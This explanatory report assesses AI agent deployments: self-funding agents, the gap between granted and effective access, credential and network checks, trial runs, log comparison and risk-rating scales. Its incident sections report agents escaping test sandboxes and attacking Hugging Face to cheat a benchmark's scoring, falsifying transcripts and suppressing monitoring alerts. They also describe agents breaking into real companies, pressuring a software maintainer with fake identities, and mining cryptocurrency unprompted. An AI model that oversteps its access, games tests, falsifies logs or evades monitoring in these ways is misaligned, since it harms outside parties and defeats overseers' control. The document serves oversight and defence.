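Several projects have tried to build agents that support themselves, but the best-documented ones all relied on people to keep running. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of projects that combine AI agents and blockchains, lists agents that fund their own operations among the areas with the least current work.

The most careful attempt is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in Japan that ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent had a fixed monthly budget and would "die" if it used the budget up. The team had removed default instructions that discourage self-preservation. During the run, the agents earned their first outside income.

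People did much of the work that kept these agents running. The researchers created accounts, repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents asked for. Early in the experiment, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep because the software woke it every five minutes. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval.

That agent, called sami, has a blog, where a post by samiopenlife titled *the paper got rejected here is what it cost* puts its spending at $2,370 and includes the sentence "I do not pay for my own existence." The blog is not an audited source, but that statement is consistent with the researchers' account. The title of an Enterprise DNA newsletter item, *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, gives a very different impression by calling the agent "self-employed."

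Spore.fun comes closer to D technically. Its agents run on sealed hardware, hold their own wallets and issue tokens to pay their costs. But the project has a named developer, Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). An agent can produce two "children" once its token reaches a set valuation, and token holders vote on the children's traits. Speculators who buy the token now fund the agent in place of a sponsor. Qu and colleagues consider most such projects fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually a joke token.

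Automaton, an open-source project, is described in its documentation as a self-improving, self-replicating agent with "No human operator required." In the same document, its creator, Sigil, reports buying more servers for the cloud service behind it.

Researchers at a laboratory associated with Alibaba were training an experimental agent called ROME when it began using their graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, nobody had told it to do this and its task did not require it. The case shows that an agent can start using resources for an unplanned purpose, but ROME was running on its developers' own machines, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected the mining and triggered an alert.

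### Why would anyone let one go?

Sceptics argue that self-sovereign agents will cost more than they earn, that cloud companies will shut them down, and that few developers want to release something they cannot control. Qu and colleagues accept that the economic objection holds for now and helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists. But they argue that costs are falling and that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow line of work, or some of the time. They think central control makes such agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did.

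That reply is a fair argument about what is possible, but it is less useful to a regulator with a small staff. The regulator needs to know whether to expect a few such agents or tens of thousands, and neither side has an estimate.

Developers' motives support the sceptics' case, at least for the next few years. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the money when an agent makes copies of itself. Each copy can keep what it earns, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each can pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because most developers want a return.

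If so, the first profitable agents like D will probably have a person behind them who collects the money and stays hidden. That person may be able to stop the agent but doesn't want to. To a victim, this looks the same as an agent whose operator is dead. Investigators may be able to tell the difference from the ledger, because an operator who takes profits has to move them out of D's wallet. Regular transfers to an address that never trades or pays for hosting would suggest that somebody is collecting and give investigators an address to watch.

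## Checking what an agent can actually reach

The tool inventory, the spending limits and the operator's name all come from records, which can be wrong or out of date. What the agent can reach (its effective access) can differ from what the operator meant it to reach (its granted access). An assessor who looks only at granted access may approve a deployment that can do far more than the records show.

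When an agent can reach more than the company intended, the cause is often an ordinary oversight. For example, a company may give deployment B, the coding agent, only a test database and forget that an engineer once saved the live database's password in a settings file on the same machine. B can read that file from its command line.

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that agents in their own tests could reach more than anyone had intended. All three were measuring how well AI agents can attack computer systems, and in each case agents acted against real people or companies outside the test.

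### Three tests that reached real systems

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents still reached the internet, an application on the cloud platform Modal and Hugging Face's production servers. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

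OpenAI let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could cheat their way to a passing score. These figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that METR itself calls "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access.

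OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know its significance. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, and by 8 July agents were online again. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 54 days after an agent first gained unintended internet access, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

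Hugging Face bore most of the harm. It found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to security benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The repair work was probably the larger burden. California alleges in a later lawsuit that it occupied Hugging Face's whole security team for two weeks, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026).

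OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

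In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 outside systems and then entered the infrastructure of a security company that had run it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so at least 12 weeks passed before Anthropic found it. Once the company started looking, it found all three in two days. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no incident has occurred.

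The three models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 identified the company's systems as real in its written reasoning and carried on. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in its reasoning and then dismissed it. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds this pattern cautiously encouraging but warns against reading much into three unplanned cases with different tasks.

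AISI's case was different because it deliberately gave its agents internet access, so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, while they attacked a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

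These actions happened between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, though the maintainer and several other strangers had to deal with the agents' attempts. It also admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person being careful.

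AISI had granted a connection for downloading tools, but an agent could also use it to write to anyone. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

California alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but no court has tested the claim.

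### Why the incidents give no rate

Neither of these rates applies to an ordinary deployment. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and 10 in 122 is about one in 12.

All three organisations had told their agents to attack something, and all three had removed or reduced the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. That is the company's own judgement, but in any case few operators would run a purchasing agent with its safeguards off and tell it to break into a computer.

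The runs also influenced each other, so counting them as separate trials would overstate the number of independent cases. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and a single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents worked together.

An ordinary deployment could also be worse in some respects. B works for months rather than hours, and it already holds credentials for live systems, so it could cause serious damage without breaking into anything.

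The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The list is useful, but we can't calculate a rate from it without knowing how many times people used those agents. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly argued that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

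The evidence for checking effective access is stronger. Three organisations with specialist security staff were wrong about what their own agents could or would reach, so a company with one part-time administrator has no reason to expect to do better.

### Lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, a Reuters report, calls the suit the first by a state over the attacks. A coalition of state attorneys general had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

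California claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants a court order to make OpenAI test safely, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves. It also wants the company to give up any profits from these practices, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

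California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents by then. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if the numbers are right, anyone who estimated the risk from public disclosures alone would have missed about two thirds of the cases.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems, but that is a stronger argument for suing more companies than for suing none.

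Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*, also a Reuters report, notes that an investigation does not necessarily lead to charges. Mayes did not name the banks or the other companies. According to Infobae, no one has disclosed what the agents did inside the banks or whether it affected any customers. An assessor should not yet treat the case as a confirmed incident.

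These proceedings are possible because OpenAI is a known company that came forward. If the attacker had been deployment D, the anonymous trading agent, California would have nobody to sue.

### Reviewing credentials

The first check is a credential review, which does not require running the agent. The assessor logs in to the agent's machine under the agent's account and looks for every password, key and access token that the account can read. These can be found in settings files, command histories and saved browser sessions. Cloud hosts also often attach an account to the machine itself, and any program on the machine can use that account.

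For each credential, the assessor then checks the issuing service's permission page to see what the credential currently allows. A label such as "read-only token" is not enough, because it shows only what someone once intended.

A review of B might find this:

| Credential on B's machine | Granted access | Effective access | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository token | Change one repository | Change every repository the company has | Issue a token for one repository |
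| Test database password | Read test data | Read test data | None needed |
| Cloud account attached to the machine | Store finished builds | Delete any stored file, including backups | Replace it with a narrower account |
| An engineer's saved browser session | None | Everything the engineer can do in the admin console | End the session and give B its own machine |

The last row would not appear in a list of the credentials the company issued to B, so the search has to start from the machine.

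Deployment C, the purchasing agent, needs the same check. The office's account with the stationery shop may have a second card that someone saved years ago. If C can select that card at the checkout, the limit on its own card doesn't cap what it can spend.

### Testing the network

A credential review cannot find systems that require no credential. To find them, the assessor runs a short program inside the agent's environment to try connecting to each address on a list. The program should be able to reach some addresses, such as the code repository, but not an outside web page that the assessor controls, the live database or other agents' sandboxes. The list should also include any service that several agents share, because agents can communicate through any place they can all write to.

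The test has to run from inside the agent's environment, because a firewall diagram shows only what access somebody intended. Anthropic lists validating all internet paths before testing among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. In its case, one request to an outside page would have shown that the machines were online.

OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they exploited previously unknown flaws. Their sandboxes might well have passed a connection test. Passing shows only that no path is open to a program that doesn't look for flaws, so the assessor should also ask what an agent would find if it got out. If the sandbox sits beside the company's live systems, moving it to a separate network may help more than another test.

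AISI's sandbox would have passed such a check too, since the connection was supposed to be open. The remedy in that case is to grant less access. AISI is now building finer network controls into its attack exercises, and it requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default. For an agent that only needs to download tools, a list of approved download sites is usually enough.

### Trial runs with dummy targets

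A trial run can show what an agent tends to do, beyond what its credentials and connections would allow. The agent gets a realistic task in a copy of its working environment where everything valuable is fake. B would get an invented customer database and a decoy password that gives no access and alerts the company if used. C would get a test card and an imitation shop. The assessor then looks for anything the agent accessed or used that the task did not require.

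Easy tasks reveal little about what an agent can reach. Before the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. AISI also found that some of its faulty prompts made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

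A good trial therefore includes tasks that the agent cannot complete with its granted access. The assessor might ask B to correct a record in a fake database that it has permission only to read. B should report that it lacks permission to make the change. If it looks for another password instead, the company discovers the problem without putting real data at risk.

All three July incidents happened during tests, so a trial run can itself cause harm. The network test should come first, and the agent should have the same safeguards as in the live deployment. Its instructions should state which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made the scope clear.

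A dummy target's name can lead an agent to a real target. One of the fictional companies in Anthropic's tests shared its name with a real website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in ".test" and ".example" for uses like this, so no real company can own one.

A handful of clean runs proves less than it seems to. If an agent oversteps with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no overstep in n runs is

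(1 − q)ⁿ.

Trial runs are good at exposing common failures, but they can easily miss rare ones. If q is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs would show no overstepping. The assessor would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a month would overstep about ten times a month.

Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A model might equally recognise that it is in a trial and behave better than it would in real use, and more runs would not remove that doubt.

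### Comparing logs

Rare failures will mostly show up in live use, and only if someone checks for them. The agent's own log contains the model's outputs and the results of its tool calls. The systems it uses keep separate records, such as the firewall's log of connections, the database's log of queries and the bank's list of card payments. Log comparison means matching the two sets of records for the same period and investigating any entry that appears in only one. If C's card statement shows a payment that is missing from C's log, either someone else is using the card or the log is incomplete.

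The comparison matters because an agent's own log can be false. OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also refers to an October report in which OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The second set of logs must therefore be kept where the agent cannot write to or delete them.

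Somebody also has to read the records. Anthropic had held the evidence of its earliest incident since April. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. AISI did better because an alert reached people while the agents were still running, although the alert came from general monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test.

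The assessor should record both how long it takes to notice a problem and how long it takes to stop it. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent outside its sandbox within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The only way to know how long stopping B would take is to revoke its credentials in a drill and time how long it takes for every process to stop.

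For D, outsiders can do only half of the comparison, because they can see its transfers but not the agent's log.

### When to check again

An assessment describes the deployment on the day of the checks. Some later events make it unreliable, and the company should decide in advance which ones require a new look:

| Event | Why the old result may be wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, or an update to an old one | It may bring its own credentials or connections | Tool inventory and credential review |
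| A higher spending limit, or a wallet that has grown | The largest possible loss has risen | A test payment above the cap |
| A model upgrade | The new model may find uses for access that the old one left alone | Trial runs, including impossible tasks |
| New sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of its work | They may inherit all its credentials and share services | Credential review and network tests between agents |
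| A new host or contractor | Each side may assume that the other closed a connection | Network tests |
| The operator or responsible employee leaves | Perhaps nobody left can stop the agent | A timed shutdown by the successor |
| An unexplained alert, or a similar incident elsewhere | The same fault may already be present | Log comparison |

A model upgrade is the easiest change to overlook, because often only the version number visibly changes. AISI's internet policy had seemed acceptable with earlier models and became unsafe without anyone altering it. Operators who rent a model should find out whether the provider can replace it without notice and, where possible, stay on the current version until they have repeated the trials with the new one.

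Running 300 trials after every plugin change is impractical. The credential search and the network test can be scripts that run every night and report any changes since the day before. A fixed set of about twenty trial tasks can run automatically after each model change, though twenty clean runs prove little. An expiry date on every assessment would also help, because some changes, such as an engineer saving a password in a settings file, don't trigger a new assessment.

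A recently repaired fault also calls for a fresh check of what agents can reach. OpenAI's outage in early July looked like a service problem with a security fix, and the company closed the route it knew about. Testing what the agents could still reach before they went back to work might have prevented what happened to Hugging Face the following week.

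## Rating a deployment on tools, money and traceability

A company with two hundred agents needs a short rating for each, so that it can compare them without rereading every credential review. The rating has to separate deployments that are easy to govern from those that are not. Published scales for agents mostly measure other properties, usually autonomy.

### What published scales measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) rates an agent by the role it leaves for its user. Its example is an agent that prepares a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives opinions while the agent leads. An approver only unblocks the agent, for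 example by supplying a password or approving a consequential step. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

These roles describe how much human attention an agent gets, not how much damage it could do. Feng and colleagues treat the reach of an agent's tools as a separate property. They also warn against reading too much into a difference of one level. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money without human help as a danger sign, but an agent that needs one simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

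It can be hard to tell which level an agent is on. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy test capability, so they show what an agent can do alone but not what its operator lets it do. Feng and colleagues would instead run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it reaches a set success rate. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs the agent, which is cheaper than a live test and avoids its risks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with the company's products to study how much autonomy people grant. An assessor who can read the permission settings often needs none of these methods, because the settings show which actions need a person's approval.

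Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's autonomy separately from its efficacy, their term for its effect on the world. Efficacy depends on the agent's level of impact and its environment. There are four levels of impact, from observing only to near-total control, and three environments: simulated, physical and "mediated", where the agent's suggestions take effect only if a person carries them out. A small effect in the physical world scores E.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, the same as a moderate effect through people. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools (A.3), but it scores E.1 for efficacy while Claude scores E.3, because AlphaGo acts only within the game.

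Payments fit this grid badly because a transfer from the wallet of deployment D, the anonymous trading agent, needs no person to carry it out and moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their levels heuristics and suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, which would help. Their other two dimensions are the complexity of an agent's goals and the generality of its skills. Both depend heavily on the model, so they would do little to distinguish A, B, C and D, which all run on the same one.

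Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework starts instead from an agent's capabilities, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) prefer this to a list of tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do several. Each capability brings known risks, which the organisation scores from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It then has to address only the risks that meet its chosen minimum scores for both.

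In the worked example, a research agent starts with 38 possible risks. The risk that a malicious website hijacks the agent through prompt injection scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The company's minimums are 3 and 4, so this risk is one of ten that stay on the list, and the team has 17 controls to adopt. A coding agent starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because the company is more cautious in that example and sets the minimum for likelihood at 3 instead of 4.

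This framework has a practical advantage over the others because it ends in a list of things to do. However, it lists "business transactions" as a single capability, whether the agent reserves a meeting room or pays every supplier. It also depends on a central team in a known organisation to fill in the scores, and nobody will do that for D.

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gives financial agents four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. A credit agent might retrieve an applicant's data, recommend terms, issue terms that a person has approved, or decide on the loan alone. Han argues that a bank must keep more evidence at each higher level, so that an auditor can establish why the agent acted. In one of Han's experiments, a routine model update moved a refused applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the cut-off for a loan. A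 bank that had kept only the updated model could not have reproduced the original refusal.

Han's levels cover tracing a decision back to its reasons, but a victim of D has to trace an action back to a person. The levels don't help with that because Han assumes there is a bank to audit.

The table compares how the four scales would treat deployment C, the purchasing agent with a capped card, and D. The placements are ours.

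| Scale | What it measures | Where C and D would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | How far the agent involves its user | C has an approver and D an observer, though perhaps nobody is left to press D's off-switch |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Close together, since both spend money without a person's help |
| Khoo and colleagues | Kinds of action and the risks they bring | Both can make business transactions |
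| Han | Authority, and the evidence it calls for | Both act autonomously |

An assessor could apply all four scales without learning that a bank can refuse C's payments and that nobody can refuse D's.

### A three-part rating

The scale below is our own illustration, and nobody has tested it. A higher number always means that the deployment is harder to govern.

| Level | Tools | Spending authority | Traceability |
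|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read or reason only | None, or proposes purchases for a person to make | Outsiders can find a verified operator |
| 1 | Narrow tools whose effects someone can undo | Pays after a person approves each payment | Only a provider knows the operator |
| 2 | Narrow tools with effects that nobody can fully undo | Pays alone, within a cap that a bank or other outsider enforces | The operator is known only by a pseudonym |
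| 3 | General tools that act, such as a command line or a logged-in browser | Pays alone from an account that a bank or broker can freeze | The operator is unknown or absent |
| 4 | (not used) | Controls a wallet from which nobody else can block a transfer | (not used) |

The assessor rates what the agent can actually reach and assigns the highest level that applies. If the agent can start other agents, it gets the highest level that any of them could get. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise reserves the top of its autonomy scale for agents that can delegate authority.

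Human approval lowers the spending level but not the tool level. The tool level stays the same because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains, whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and the cost of reversing it, not on who authorised it. For example, a wire transfer is no easier to recover if a manager approved it.

The scale also leaves out how capable the model is. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that an agent's capability should inform, but not determine, how much autonomy it gets. A more capable model can still make existing permissions more dangerous, so the rating needs a date and a model version.

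Levels show what kind of authority an agent has but not how much is at stake, so each rating also needs a short note on the worst plausible outcome:

| Deployment | Tools | Money | Traceability | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research assistant | 0 | 0 | 0 | Its user acts on a false report |
| B: coding agent | 3 | 0 | 0 | It deletes the live database and the backups |
| C: purchasing agent | 1 | 2 | 0 | It wastes 500 dollars a month, plus anything it agrees to buy on credit |
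| D: trading agent | At least 2 | 4 | 2 | It loses the whole wallet and harms people who cannot find its operator |

C gets 1 for tools because shops take back most office supplies, but it should get 3 if it orders through a browser logged in to other accounts. D's rating for tools is a minimum, because outsiders can see its transfers on the blockchain but can't see whether it also has a command line. An assessor who has to guess is safer recording the highest level that the evidence leaves open and saying that it is a guess.

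### Why adding the numbers misleads

Combining the three numbers into one would hide the difference between B and C. Both would score 3, although B could destroy the company's records while C's card is limited to 500 dollars a month.

Longer questionnaires have the same problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve properties from 1 to 3. (It is unrelated to the Singaporean framework with the same initials.) In its illustrative examples, physical agents such as surgical robots and self-driving cars total 23 points, while ordinary tool-using agents total 25. The physical agents can injure people, but they score lower because they reach few computer systems and have few ways to leak data.

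Liu and colleagues deal with this by putting any agent with even one 3 in the top tier, whatever its average. This keeps harmless properties from hiding a serious danger, but four of their seven example types end up in the top tier and none in the lowest. A company would still need another way to choose among most of its riskier agents.

Counting tools can distort a risk score, as Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show in *Recursive Governance*. Their example is a read-only document indexer with 60 tools. A plain sum gives it 32 points, 30 of them for its tools, which would wrongly rank it near the top tier. They therefore cap the tool points at 20 and weight them at 40%, which cuts the indexer's score to 9.2. But four wire-transfer tools, at 5 points each, also reach 20, so only the separate impact score distinguishes them from the indexer's 60 tools.

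A bigger problem with adding is that the properties affect each other. Suppose an agent keeps doing harm at a steady rate until someone stops it. A rough estimate of the loss is

loss = hourly harm × (hours to detect + hours to trace + hours to stop) × share that nobody can recover.

Suppose C and D each cost other people $200 an hour, C by placing and cancelling orders and D by selling a worthless token. All the inputs below are invented.

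| Case | Hours to detect + trace + stop | Share nobody can recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 + 0 + 0.1 | 20% | $84 |
| D | 24 + 240 + 24 | 100% | $57,600 |
| D, if its operator is known at once | 24 + 0 + 24 | 100% | $9,600 |
| D, if victims can recover 80% | 24 + 240 + 24 | 20% | $11,520 |
| D, with both changes | 24 + 0 + 24 | 20% | $1,920 |

The same hourly harm costs almost 700 times as much from D as from C, because D does harm for about 137 times as long and victims permanently lose five times as much of each dollar.

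Identifying D's operator at once would save 48,000 dollars, and making 80% of the money recoverable would save 46,080. Together that is 94,080 dollars, more than D cost, because the savings overlap. Money that victims get back no longer depends on how fast anyone finds the operator. If 80% is already recoverable, identifying the operator at once saves only 9,600 dollars. A points system that subtracts two points for a known operator would subtract two whether the saving was 48,000 dollars or 9,600.

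The result depends on guesses about the inputs. If investigators needed two days to trace D instead of ten, the loss would fall from 57,600 to 19,200 dollars. An assessor should therefore try a low and a high value for each input before relying on the result.

Stopping an agent also sometimes doesn't require tracing its operator. If D's cloud host can switch off the machine without knowing who rents it, the 240 hours of tracing no longer add to the loss, which is then 9,600 dollars, the same as if the operator had been known from the start. Victims would still want the operator's name afterwards to claim compensation.

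### How the rating can go wrong

The scale is ordinal, so its levels rank deployments without measuring how far apart they are. There is no evidence that the step from narrow to general tools is as large as the step from a capped card to an open account. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists arithmetic on ordinal scores as one of 24 problems with risk matrices, which are grids that combine a likelihood rating with a severity rating. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that little research has tested whether these grids improve decisions.

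An assessor can catch this error by changing the numbers while keeping their order, then ranking the deployments again. Raising the top tool level from 3 to 6 gives B a higher total than C, while raising level 2 for money to 6 instead puts C ahead of B. A ranking that changes this easily reflects the choice of numbers rather than the deployments.

Krisper would abandon such scales for fully quantitative estimates. That is good advice where people have the data, as insurers do for car accidents, but nobody yet has reliable rates of harm for ordinary agent deployments. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple scores can outperform intuition if someone checks their predictions against what happened. A company can start by keeping its old ratings and comparing them each year with its incidents and near misses.

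Operators will also learn where the thresholds are. In the scheme of Narayanan and Nagaraj, one simulated agent, which reports a bank's capital, scores

0.6 × (10 × 4) + 0.4 × 12.5 = 29.0,

where 10 is its impact, 4 its autonomy and 12.5 its tool points. The top tier begins at 28.5. If the bank removes one tool that makes reversible changes, worth 2.5 points, the score falls to 28.0 and the agent drops a tier. The bank then has to collect only 200 samples of the agent's reasoning for its monitoring baseline, not 500, though the agent is hardly any safer.

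Operators could game the three-part rating in similar ways. C's operator could move it from level 2 to level 1 for money by adding an approval button that an employee presses without looking. An operator could also split one large budget among ten agents, each with a low-limit card. Many deployments just below a threshold and few just above it would suggest gaming, as would a tool that is removed before the review and restored the week after.

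Rare catastrophes are harder to spot because the evidence usually looks reassuring. Suppose B has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of destroying records worth 20 million dollars, while C makes an 84-dollar mistake every week. B's expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year and C's is 4,368. But B has a 99.75% chance of going five years without destroying any records, and in that case anyone who ranked the two by past incidents would put C first.

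A minimum score for likelihood can exclude such a risk from the list. Under the minimums that Khoo and colleagues use for their research agent, a risk with the highest possible impact and a likelihood of 3 would be excluded. The loss formula doesn't help much with B either, because deleting a database takes seconds and quick detection cannot bring it back. The warning sign is a mild rating next to a worst outcome that the organisation could not survive. That outcome should be enough to trigger a closer look, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

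Each rating also covers only one deployment, but many deployments may fail at the same time. If 10,000 agents like C, all with low ratings, used the same model and an update made them all place the wrong orders on the same morning, losses of 84 dollars each would add up to 840,000 dollars, more than 14 times D's loss.

Finance already depends on shared systems to this degree. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications filed from 2019 to 2023 in the six largest reporting states. Each year, two underwriting systems made between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated decisions. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automated decisions through a single provider. Han notes that this shows shared dependence, not joint failure. These systems are also not agents.

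Narayanan and Nagaraj cover part of this problem by mapping which agents use each other's outputs. In their simulation of 17 agents, when one fails, it blocks the six that depend on it and the other ten keep running. But agents that don't use each other's outputs can still fail together if they use the same model. An assessor can find agents with shared suppliers by recording the model, scaffolding and main tool suppliers of every deployment and counting how often each appears. In live use, similar errors at unrelated companies soon after one supplier's update would be a sign of a shared failure.

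The three numbers don't measure a deployment's benefits. Liu and colleagues concede that their strict top tier could discourage useful tools, and cite ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which they credit with large gains in clinical efficiency despite its high-risk features. They argue that early scrutiny leads to better innovation in the long run. That may be true, but a clinic that waits a year for approval goes without the tool's benefits during that year, and incident logs won't record the loss.

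A company that ignores benefits will approve many agents that save a few minutes and refuse the ones that would save weeks. Its staff may then run the refused agents on personal accounts, where nobody rates them. The assessor should write down what happens if the company refuses an agent, including how people do the work now and how often they get it wrong. An agent that sometimes pays the wrong invoice may still be better than an overworked clerk who does so more often.

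Two assessors can also disagree about the same agent, and Liu and colleagues list subjective scoring among the limits of their framework. In their own examples, transaction agents get only 1 point for authority, although they are described as able to execute financial actions and the rubric gives 3 points for full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would have moved them from the middle tier to the top. The easiest check is to have two people rate the same ten deployments without conferring. Where their levels differ, either the definition is too vague or one of them knows something about the agent that the other missed.

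## Deciding which deployments to oversee first

Once a company has rated its agents, it has to decide what to do about each one. It can require a person's approval before certain actions, log what the agent does, monitor it live, have somebody outside the team review it, or refuse to run it. Every option except refusal takes staff time, and refusal means losing the work the agent would have done.

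The right oversight measure depends on which part of the rating is high. An agent with powerful tools needs approval before it takes irreversible actions, and logs that it cannot alter. An agent that can spend money needs a spending cap and payment alerts. If nobody can find the operator, no one can approve actions or hand over logs, so a company that deals with the agent can only monitor it or refuse it service.

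The table applies this to the four deployments. The numbers are the levels for tools, money and traceability, and the measures are our suggestions.

| Deployment | Approval | Logging | Live monitoring | Independent review | Refuse it if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research assistant (0, 0, 0) | None | Session log | None | An occasional spot check | Someone adds a tool that acts and skips the new rating |
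| B: coding agent (3, 0, 0) | Before releases and any deletion of live data | Agent's log, plus database and firewall logs that it cannot reach | Alerts that pause it | Before launch and after each model change | It can delete both the live database and the backups |
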